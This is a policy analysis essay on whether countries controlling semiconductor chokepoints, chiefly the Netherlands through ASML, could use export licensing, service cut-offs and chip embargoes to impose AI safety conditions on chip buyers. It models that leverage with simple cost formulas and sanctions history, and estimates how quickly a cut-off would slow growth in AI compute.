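# Using control of semiconductor supply to impose AI safety conditions

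## The supply chain for AI chips and the countries that hold its critical parts

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems on specialised processors, nearly all of which depend on a small group of factories and machine makers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States. Several steps in making these processors have only one or two suppliers worldwide. A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly replace or avoid. A holder is a country with legal authority over a company or factory at a chokepoint. Some writers on AI policy have suggested that a holder could impose a supply condition, which would require the buyer or the end user of the chips to meet a safety requirement in order to receive, or keep receiving, machines, chips, parts or service.

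Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, suggested that ASML, a little-known Dutch manufacturer of the most advanced machines for printing chips, might be a key to regulating AI. In the summer of 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch daily *De Volkskrant* that ASML should sell its best machines only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control. They chiefly had Elon Musk in mind as a buyer. His planned chip venture, Terafab, could cost as much as $119 billion, according to IO+'s *Elon Musk's Terafab puts the chip sector under pressure* (2026). ASML, however, had invited Musk to speak at an internal conference because of Terafab, and some of its employees objected, according to NL Times' *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash*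 (2026).

The Netherlands could use export licensing to block the sale of advanced chipmaking machines to Musk's Terafab, because ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship them out of the European Union. According to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*, the government extended that requirement to more models in September 2024 and promised to judge applications case by case. ASML (2025) told the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* that it applies for the licence and the government decides. But the government justified the 2024 rules by the military uses of advanced chips, so refusing a licence over the way a buyer trains its AI models would be a new use of the power. Terafab has also taken on the American chipmaker Intel as its production partner, so the buyer might be Intel, and a condition written only for Musk would not apply to it.

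People want to attach safety conditions to chip supply mainly because they see few alternatives. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, in which the only constraints are financial and physical. He sees little sign of an arms-control agreement. Chips are one of the physical constraints, and supply conditions would make them a bargaining tool.

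The safety conditions vary in how much they demand. The mildest would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report how much compute (processing capacity) they use and what their safety tests found. Inspections would let outsiders check those reports in the data centre. Training limits might cap the compute used for a single model, or delay a larger training run until the developer passes certain tests. Arms-control terms would bind governments, for instance through a mutual ceiling on training or a promise to keep AI out of particular weapons decisions. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) accepts that the concern about AI is justified but rejects the Dutch proposal because he argues that only international agreements can restrain AI meaningfully. His objection doesn't fully rule out the idea, since a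 country might use its control over supply to bring about such an agreement. Whether it could do so depends first on which parts of the supply chain it holds.

### From a design to a data centre

The United States leads in design, the first step in making an AI processor. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, cites an estimate that the Californian company Nvidia holds up to 84% of the world market. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, mostly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and an American-based unit of Germany's Siemens. *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024) also counts both design and design software as American strengths. No middle power (a state with real economic or technical weight, other than the United States and China) has a comparable position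 at this step.

A factory, or fab, then uses lithography to print the design onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time, by shining light through or off a patterned mask. Light with a shorter wavelength can print a finer pattern in one pass. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. Each machine costs about $250 million and contains more than 100,000 parts, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). Two German companies supply parts that ASML cannot readily buy elsewhere. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide the light, and Trumpf makes the laser that produces it by striking droplets of molten tin. Germany therefore has a potential say in EUV supply as well, and the forum post *The EU could hold AI capabilities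 development hostage* pairs ASML's machines with Zeiss's optics for that reason. The United States also has a claim because the machines contain American technology.

The older method is deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which uses light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer. It can still make fairly advanced chips if the fab prints the same layer several times, but this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects, according to Yadav and Advani, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East. The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV equipment, so the Dutch position is weaker here than in EUV. DUV matters a great deal for China, which has never received an EUV machine from ASML and makes its best chips on the older equipment. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 DUV immersion machines,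 and plans to increase each by 30% in 2027. A few dozen machines a year, most of them for a handful of customers, are few enough for a licensing office to track individually.

Lithography is only one part of wafer processing. Fabs also coat, etch, clean and inspect each wafer many times, and ASML told *Nieuwsuur* that nobody can make a chip with its machines alone. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the other equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that American firms supplied more than half of the foreign equipment that the leading Chinese fabs were buying in 2024. Japan's largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, is the main supplier of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes up the pattern, and develop it after exposure. Three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka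 Kogyo, together dominate the supply of photoresist, according to ORF Middle East. EUV machines cannot print patterns without it, so Japan holds a chokepoint that the public debate about ASML tends to overlook.

Taiwan's critical part of the supply chain is manufacturing the chips. Nvidia owns no factory for its processors, so it hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry by a wide margin is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. IDC (2026) expected TSMC's share for the year to be 44%, using a wider definition of the market that includes chipmakers that manufacture their own non-memory designs.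 Clingendael's mid-2025 estimate is more relevant here because it covers only the most advanced chips, and it puts the share at more than 90%.

That last figure may be falling. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both released products made on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. But those products were a laptop processor and a phone chip, which does not show that either firm could take over Nvidia's orders. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* links Nvidia's Blackwell processors to TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and TrendForce found that TSMC's production lines for that generation and the next were fully booked. So far, Intel gives the United States little more than a foothold at this step for AI processors.

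A processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, so that data travels only a very short distance. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the two companies' combined share rose slightly, from 79% to 83%, even as SK Hynix's fell. For a government considering supply conditions, the combined share matters most, provided the government can get both companies to cooperate.

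In the packaging step, TSMC mounts the processor and its HBM stacks on a common base, using a technique it calls CoWoS. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Other packaging firms take the orders TSMC cannot fill, so Taiwan's control over packaging is somewhat weaker than its control over the processor itself.

Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States build the finished modules into servers. With so many capable assemblers, this step would make a poor chokepoint. Most of the servers then go to the United States. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, gives the United States 74.5% of the measured performance of the world's AI computing clusters, China 14.1% and the European Union 4.8%. Zafar, in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is ‘Quite Behind’ in AI Race*, puts American buyers' share of advanced chips at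 80%. The United States therefore holds the beginning of the chain, most of its end, and a large part of the equipment in between. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* rates its overall position in the industry as the strongest of any country. The middle powers hold a few steps that the United States currently cannot do without.

### Where a firm sits and where it produces

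Terms like "Dutch machines" and "Korean memory" conflate where a supplier has its headquarters with where production takes place. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) recorded the two separately for 47 countries and territories, and found that they can differ widely. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts production for only one. Vietnam hosts production for four positions, but its own companies are linked to only one.

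The government of the country where a firm is headquartered deals with the people who run it. It can regulate what the firm shares with foreigners, block a takeover, or attach conditions to a subsidy. It may also try to control what the firm's foreign subsidiaries sell, though this could conflict with the law of the country where they operate. The government of the country where a factory stands can stop shipments at the border or inspect the factory, whoever owns it. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes government control. For example, a company may be based in a country whose law gives ministers no power over the sale in question.

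ASML is unusual in that the Netherlands has both its head office and the final assembly of its machines, so the Dutch government has authority over the company and can also stop its machines at the border. The United States has authority over Micron, but the company makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments control what leaves. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, but it now also makes chips in Arizona. Foreign fabs don't change Taiwan's authority over the company. Wafers from Arizona still pass through Taiwanese customs if they go to Taiwan for packaging, so Taiwan loses physical control only of chips that are both made and packaged abroad.

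### What a holder can withhold

A holder has up to three things to withhold: new machines, finished chips, and service with spare parts. Each acts on a different party.

Refusing to sell a buyer new machines limits the factories it can build or expand. The Terafab proposal uses this measure, which suits Terafab because a chip venture without machines can produce nothing. It is poorly suited to most American AI developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 went to Taiwan, 31% to South Korea, 23% to China and only 13% to the United States. A developer that runs Nvidia processors buys nothing from ASML. To affect that developer, the Netherlands would have to set terms for TSMC, TSMC would have to pass them on to Nvidia, and Nvidia would have to pass them on to the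 developer. Any of these steps could fail. One advantage of the measure is that ASML could probably sell a barred customer's machines to another buyer, because it expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028.

Finished chips are much closer to the developer in the supply chain. If Taiwan stopped processors on their way to a data centre, the developer planning to install them would notice at once. South Korea's memory reaches developers less directly, because SK Hynix and Samsung deliver high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be packaged with the processor, and much of that packaging is done in Taiwan. A Korean embargo on HBM would therefore affect TSMC and Nvidia first, and it would also harm customers that had kept every safety promise, unless South Korea could tie each shipment to a known end user.

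Service is the least visible of the three and the only one that affects machines a buyer already has. Lithography machines need the maker's engineers, spare parts and software for as long as they run. ASML's sales from service and upgrades to installed machines were €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its €9.3 billion total. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports more than 300 ASML systems in China and calls servicing the critical lever, because Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines to expand for three years without new ones. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) recommends restricting servicing as well as sales. However, machines don't stop as soon as the engineers leave, which weakens the threat of withdrawing service.

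Shutting machines down remotely may be faster. According to *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), a summary in the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do this to TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. That claim concerns wartime, and a government that disabled a customer's working factory over a missed safety report would give every other customer a reason to look for a different supplier. Terafab would at first have no installed machines to switch off or stop repairing, but its partner Intel has them, so Terafab would be exposed to a service cut-off before its own first machine arrived.

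## How a threat to withhold supply produces leverage

Leverage is the power to change another party's decision that comes from being able to withhold something it needs. The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early account of it in his 1945 study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. According to Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026), Hirschman argued that trade can be politically harmful even when both sides enter it freely and gain from it. Because a chipmaker profits from ASML's machines, it has a lot to lose if deliveries stop.

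The potential loss of supply gives a holder leverage only if the buyer expects that loss to follow from refusing the holder's condition. The outcome therefore depends on how the buyer weighs accepting the condition against losing supply, and on whether the holder would carry out the threat.

### When the buyer gives way

Suppose the Dutch government tells a chipmaker that it will get no more EUV machines unless the AI developers it supplies report their safety tests. Let C be what it would cost the buyer to meet the condition, D the damage a cut-off would do, and p the chance, in the buyer's own estimate, that the government will stop the machines if the buyer refuses. The buyer gives way when

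C < p × D

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a cut-off would cost the buyer €1 billion. If the supplier demands reporting that costs €10 million, the buyer should accept when it thinks the supplier is more than 1% likely to carry out the threat. If the supplier instead demands a cap on training that would cost the buyer €500 million in lost orders, that probability has to exceed 50%. A threat that is credible enough to secure a mild condition may therefore fail to secure a demanding one.

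This assumes that the buyer will keep its supply if it complies. The buyer may doubt that, for example because it expects further demands or thinks the US government might order a cut-off anyway. If q is the chance of losing supply despite complying, the buyer complies only when C < (p − q) × D. A buyer that fully believes the threat may still refuse if it expects to lose the machines either way.

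The size of D depends on how hard the product is to replace. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) also expects the holder of a true chokepoint to be able to do much more harm than it suffers, and to have about 90% of the market. EUV machines easily meet that market-share threshold, as do Taiwan's most advanced chips on Clingendael's estimate, while South Korea's 83% of the HBM market falls a little short. A large market share can also overstate how hard a product is to replace. China supplied roughly three-quarters of American imports of medical masks in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled N95 mask output.

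### When the holder carries out the threat

If the buyer refuses, the holder has its own sum to do. Let G be what it gains by carrying out the threat, L what it loses in sales, and R the retaliation it expects (the chance of retaliation times the harm it would do). The holder goes ahead only when

G > L + R

By this stage the buyer has already refused the safety commitment the holder wanted, so G includes only what the cut-off achieves by itself. The cut-off might slow a developer the holder considers dangerous, or pressure the buyer until it reconsiders. It would also make the holder's next threat easier to believe.

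Fishman distinguishes attrition, which aims to weaken the target, from coercion, which aims to change its policy. US chip controls on China are attrition, so withholding the goods is itself the goal. A coercive threat, however, has already partly failed if it has to be carried out. Evidence that American export controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking is therefore of little use in judging whether a Dutch condition on supply could change anyone's safety practices.

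G also depends on how much the holder cares about AI safety. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that AI debates in many middle powers and emerging economies centre on dependence on foreign suppliers. Those debates have rarely covered rogue AI agents or other large-scale dangers. A buyer that follows them may conclude that a government there wouldn't accept much harm for the sake of a safety test.

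The buyer estimates p from the holder's G, L and R, so even a very large threat can fail to be believed. Making the threat bigger raises D, but it usually also raises L and R, which lowers p. If p falls faster than D rises, the larger threat gives less leverage. Fishman's example is Donald Trump's threat of a 25% tariff on Canada, which sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States. The threatened damage was severe, but one estimate put the cost to American households at about $700 each, and the administration exempted the vast majority of Canadian goods. By December 2025, the effective tariff rate was 3.1%.

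A holder can make its threat more believable by starting small, but Fishman warns that gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers. The holder could also write the condition into the export licence, so that a machine doesn't ship until the buyer shows that it complies. Ministers then wouldn't need to make a new decision to punish a buyer, though the buyer could still lobby them for an exemption.

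### A worked example with ASML's sales

ASML's accounts give a rough size for L. In October 2026 the company narrowed its sales forecast for the year to between €44 billion and €45 billion (CNA, *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand*, 2026). It still expected about 20% of sales to come from China (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). At the midpoint of the forecast, that is about €8.9 billion from China and €35.6 billion from everyone else.

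In a narrow refusal lasting a year, the Netherlands would block six EUV machines bound for a single American customer. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter, or about €240 million each, so the order would be worth about €1.4 billion. Demand exceeds what ASML can build, so this example assumes that ASML sells five of the six machines to other customers. In a broad refusal of the same length, the Netherlands would try to cut off American AI developers altogether. Those developers depend mainly on factories in Asia, so this example assumes that the Netherlands refuses every customer outside China.

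| | One American customer | Every customer outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Sales refused | €1.4 billion | €35.6 billion |
| Sales lost after resale | €0.24 billion | €35.6 billion |
| Gross profit lost, at a 56% margin | €0.13 billion | €20 billion |
| Damage to the buyers, D (assumed) | €5 billion | €200 billion |
| Cost of the condition, C (assumed) | €0.5 billion | €10 billion |
| The buyers give way if p is above | 10% | 5% |

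The sales forecast, China's share, the price per machine and the margin come from ASML's published results and forecasts. The size of the order, the resale, the damage to the buyers and the cost of the condition are assumptions. Treating every customer outside China as a supplier to American AI also overstates the broad case somewhat, because some make chips for cars or phones.

The broad threat can succeed if buyers see a 5% chance that ASML will carry it out, compared with 10% for the narrow threat, but carrying it out would cost ASML about 150 times as much gross profit and might put the company out of business. At the same margin, the remaining Chinese business would bring in about €5 billion of gross profit. That is less than ASML's research, sales and administrative costs, which would total €6.4 billion over a year at the rate forecast for the third quarter (€1.2 billion for research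 and €0.4 billion for sales and administration). Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, likewise expect that cutting off one of ASML's few key markets could, in the extreme, lead to its collapse. American buyers can also work out what a broad refusal would cost ASML. If they put the chance of one at 1%, they expect €2 billion of damage and will not accept a condition that costs €10 billion. A single customer that puts the chance of a narrow refusal at 20% expects €1 billion of damage and should accept a condition that costs €500 million.

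The table leaves out retaliation, which could easily be the largest item in the narrow case. A 10% chance of American measures that cost the Dutch economy €5 billion would add €0.5 billion to the holder's expected costs, nearly four times the lost gross profit. The American response could be out of proportion to six machines and unrelated to chips. Sim and colleagues point out that the Netherlands depends on the United States for security and access to the financial system.

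Most of the cost of the narrow refusal would also fall on ASML's shareholders rather than the Dutch treasury. ASML paid €1.15 billion in income tax in the Netherlands in 2025, on worldwide sales of €32.7 billion. At that ratio, the refusal would cost the treasury less than €10 million a year in lost income tax. Ministers might therefore see it as less costly than ASML does, unless American retaliation hurts Dutch voters.

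A threat against China would risk up to €8.9 billion in sales of service and of DUV and other older machines. The Netherlands could offer EUV machines only as a reward for good behaviour, and the US government would almost certainly object.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some states can make such threats. Users of global networks tend to join where others already are, so over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or bar others from using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the United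 States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

In their account, a state needs both legal authority over the hub and institutions that let it use that authority, such as suitable laws and a capable agency. Domestic norms can also restrict its use. The Netherlands has legal authority over ASML, though Washington has a claim too. Dutch institutions are less well suited. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell argues that the European Union's mixture of national and supranational authority makes it harder to build this kind of power. The panopticon effect might still be useful to the Dutch, because ASML's engineers work inside the fabs that a supply condition would cover.

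Farrell and Newman's theory explains who can make a threat better than it predicts whether anyone will give in. A hub position makes D large but does not determine L or R, and R has probably grown since 2019. Farrell and Newman returned to the subject in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), after the June 2025 trade truce between Washington and Beijing. In Farrell's summary, the United States is finding out what it is like when others use its own methods against it.

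### How often economic pressure has worked

Nobody has a dataset of supply conditions for AI safety, so the closest evidence comes from economic sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 3rd edition, 2007) examined about 200 episodes from the First World War to 2000 and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of them. The success rate was about half for modest policy changes and about 30% for regime change and other major changes. Asking developers to report their safety tests resembles a modest demand. A binding limit on training looks much more like a major one, because a government may see it as giving up its lead in a military technology.

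These percentages depend heavily on judgement. The team scored each episode from one to four for how far the target met the demand, and again for how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. Elliott reasonably replied that sanctions can contribute to a result alongside other pressure, but a holder like the Netherlands would have no military pressure to add.

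Counting only the sanctions that governments impose introduces a different error. A target that intends to give way has good reason to do so at the threat stage, so the targets that end up sanctioned are unusually stubborn. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) and found that threats had brought larger concessions than imposed sanctions. The TIES dataset (Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions) records both threats and sanctions, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Its success rate rises substantially if negotiated settlements count as successes, so the result again depends a good deal on the coder's judgment. The better record of threats also does not mean that any given threat is likely to work, since governments presumably prefer to make threats they expect to succeed.

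Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments readily impose sanctions on adversaries but gain little from them, because an adversary expects more conflicts and fears that conceding now will weaken it in later ones. Governments are more reluctant to pressure allies, but allies concede more. On this account, the Netherlands should be more likely to win concessions from American buyers than from Chinese ones.

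A 50% success rate for modest demands is probably too optimistic for the Dutch case, though, even if one accepts the coding. In most of Hufbauer and colleagues' episodes, the country applying sanctions had an economy more than ten times the size of its target's. If the Netherlands imposed a condition on American firms, the target would have the far larger economy. The Dutch monopoly on a vital machine makes up for some of the difference in size, but it does not protect the Netherlands from retaliation in other areas.

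### Whether the threat works more than once

Once a buyer has been threatened, it has reason to prepare for another threat. The Stanford memo suggests that a country's leverage in AI may be a "depreciating asset", which it can use, or even threaten to use, only once before others diversify away from it. Countries that were not themselves threatened may also prepare. Fishman writes that after the United States restricted Russian access to its financial system in 2014, China began building its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries.

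ASML's managers make a similar argument about lithography. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese customers have little motive to develop their own machines as long as they can buy ASML's, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026). Finance chief Roger Dassen said that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict DUV sales to China, would speed up Chinese development, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Both men have a commercial interest in opposing restrictions, since China's share of ASML's equipment sales had just risen from 14% to 23% in one quarter. Existing controls have also already given Beijing plenty of motive to develop domestic machines. Segye Ilbo reports that a Chinese company showed a prototype EUV light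 source in October and claimed that 90% of it was domestically made. But a light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and Fouquet says China still has a very long way to go.

One reply is that diversification takes time. Sim and colleagues expect replacing ASML's EUV machines to take years, because a rival would have to rebuild engineering knowledge that ASML and its suppliers accumulated over decades. A single successful threat might be enough if it produced something lasting, such as a treaty with its own inspectors. A single threat would be less useful for imposing a condition that the holder has to renew with every shipment.

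A holder can also make the condition easy to meet. Developing a new lithography machine costs many billions of euros with no guarantee of success, so a buyer concerned only about the cost of reporting safety tests would do better to report them. Buyers look for alternatives when they fear that a small condition will grow into a large one. A holder that wants to use its leverage repeatedly therefore has to convince buyers that its demands will stay limited, which is difficult because one government cannot easily make promises on behalf of the next.

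### When every country builds up its chokepoints

Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan raise a broader objection in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Farrell summarises in Programmable Mutter. They argue that governments focus on their own leverage and the leverage others have over them, and neglect what happens when many countries build leverage at once. Each country's attempt to protect itself makes the others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen have called this the economic security dilemma, after the older idea that a state arming for defence can frighten its neighbours into arming too.

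Farrell and his co-authors take their main evidence from China. They attribute its rapid accumulation of chokepoints to its leaders' belief that the United States could threaten them through global networks while they had no way to respond. The agencies and legal powers China then created closely resemble the American ones. The essay also warns that officials who expect to hit selected targets precisely often cause wide damage, which makes retaliation more likely. Countries that leave a shared market can set off a similar spiral without any threat. Fishman cites research by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each departure makes the market less valuable to those who remain and so encourages more of them to leave.

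Supporters of supply conditions can answer that a safety requirement differs from an ordinary export ban. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma becomes milder when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A condition that applies equally to American, Chinese and Dutch developers, and that any of them can meet without giving up a commercial or military advantage, would look more defensive than a ban on one country. The proposal in *De Volkskrant* does poorly by this standard because it was aimed chiefly at one American buyer. Even a neutral rule would leave the licensing office with the power to impose a hostile one later, and buyers would have to consider that when deciding how much to depend on Dutch machines.

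## How long a supply cut-off takes to slow AI development

A threat to withhold supply gives more leverage if the damage would come soon. A developer that expects to finish an important model within a year has little reason to fear a chip shortage that would not start for two years. The delay depends mostly on how many production steps separate the withheld item from a working data centre. Engineers only have to install a finished processor, but they have to assemble and test a lithography machine before it can help produce usable chips.

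### Finished chips and memory

The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to bring newly delivered hardware into paid use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If Taiwan stopped shipping processors, data centres would therefore start to run short of new ones within weeks or a few months.

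They would still have some chips waiting to be installed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. About 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. Installing the rest would have raised working compute by 25% in the first case and 67% in the second, even if no more chips had arrived.

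A Korean embargo on HBM would take somewhat longer to affect data centres because the memory must first be packaged into AI chips. Buyers probably have little HBM in reserve. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Micron would continue to supply its 18% of the market unless the United States, Taiwan or Japan joined the embargo.

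China's experience suggests that buyers can soften the effects of a ban on finished chips for years. Fedasiuk and Torres, in their American Enterprise Institute report, write that most of the 800,000 AI accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used TSMC-made silicon that China had imported before US sanctions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. American developers would find this harder because they need far more chips and already want more than they can buy.

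### Service and spare parts

Without ASML's maintenance, yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese fabs would fall within 12–18 months, according to IO+, which gives no source for the figure. The figure is at least plausible, because the American Enterprise Institute report says that DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers on site, and the fabs would have missed two or three services by then. Yields would fall later if the fabs had a stock of spare parts, and sooner if a part that only ASML makes broke down.

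The effect might also be smaller than the holder expects. Critics of a service ban argue that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese firms were already upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. But upgrading a working machine is easier than keeping it accurate for years without the maker's parts, so the report doesn't show that China could do without ASML's service.

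A cut-off would probably affect EUV machines sooner. Their lasers vaporise about 50,000 droplets of tin per second, and some of the tin settles on a nearby mirror, which engineers have to clean or replace. This faster effect would hit TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, not Chinese fabs.

### New machines

Refusing new EUV machines takes longest to have an effect, because a new machine doesn't contribute to finished chips until long after it is delivered. ASML ships each machine in pieces (one at an Intel site weighs 165 tons), and its engineers reassemble it in the customer's fab. The fab then has to test the machine and adjust its other equipment. After that, an advanced wafer typically spends three months or more in production, partly because it goes through more than 80 lithography steps.

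Suppose an ASML machine takes six months to install and test, wafer production takes three to four months, and packaging, server assembly and installation in a data centre take another three to four. If the Netherlands blocked the export of a machine in January 2027, this would not affect the amount of working compute until early 2028. Until then, the supply of chips would continue to grow as fabs brought earlier deliveries into use. The delay would be longer if the government refused only new orders, because ASML's customers are already discussing machines for 2029 and 2030.

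### How far computing power falls behind

The stock of AI compute has been growing so quickly that even a short interruption would leave a large gap. Suppose that the stock is 1 today and multiplies by g each year. After t years it would normally be gᵗ. If all deliveries stop, it stays at 1, and the shortfall is

1 − 1/gᵗ

If deliveries continue but stop growing, the stock increases by the same amount each year. That amount is the natural logarithm of g, the rate at which the stock is growing at the start. The shortfall is then

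1 − (1 + t × ln g)/gᵗ

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so g was 3. But in October 2026 it estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with weak evidence of a further slowdown. If additions keep growing at that pace, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, so 2.5 is a better value of g for a cut-off that starts now.

| Shortfall against the trend | Stock grows 3 times a year | Stock grows 2.5 times a year |
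|---|---|---|
| No new chips, after one year | 67% | 60% |
| No new chips, after two years | 89% | 84% |
| Added compute frozen, after one year | 30% | 23% |
| Added compute frozen, after two years | 64% | 55% |
| Number of chips frozen, after one year | 20% | 13% |
| Number of chips frozen, after two years | 48% | 35% |

The last two rows account for better chips. A fab that gets no new machines can still make improved designs with its existing ones, and Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Some of that improvement came from finer printing, which may need new machines, and some from less precise arithmetic, where few easy gains remain. The true figure for a refusal to supply machines probably lies between the two frozen cases.

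If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million at the end of 2027. Stopping supply completely throughout 2027 would hold the stock at 50 million, while holding production at its end-2026 rate would let it reach about 96 million. These figures are rough because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Chips wearing out would change them little, since most of the stock is less than two years old.

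A refusal to supply new machines would start to freeze output only after about a year. If the Netherlands began refusing in January 2027, compute would therefore be only 13% to 23% below trend at the beginning of 2029. The shortfall may be even smaller, because TSMC could shift some of its phone-chip capacity to AI processors.

### Installed chips and better algorithms

Developers would keep every chip they had before the cut-off. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips were still being used to train frontier models a median of 3.9 years after their release. Newer chips were constantly replacing old ones during that time, so developers cut off from new supply would presumably use theirs for longer. Epoch AI also notes that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

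The largest developers could even keep expanding for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15–20%. If the world's stock of compute stopped growing, those two could double their share by outbidding smaller users. Capacity can change hands quickly, as it did when Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A general embargo might therefore hurt universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses well before it slowed the developers that worried the holder. The room to expand this way is shrinking, because both companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock.

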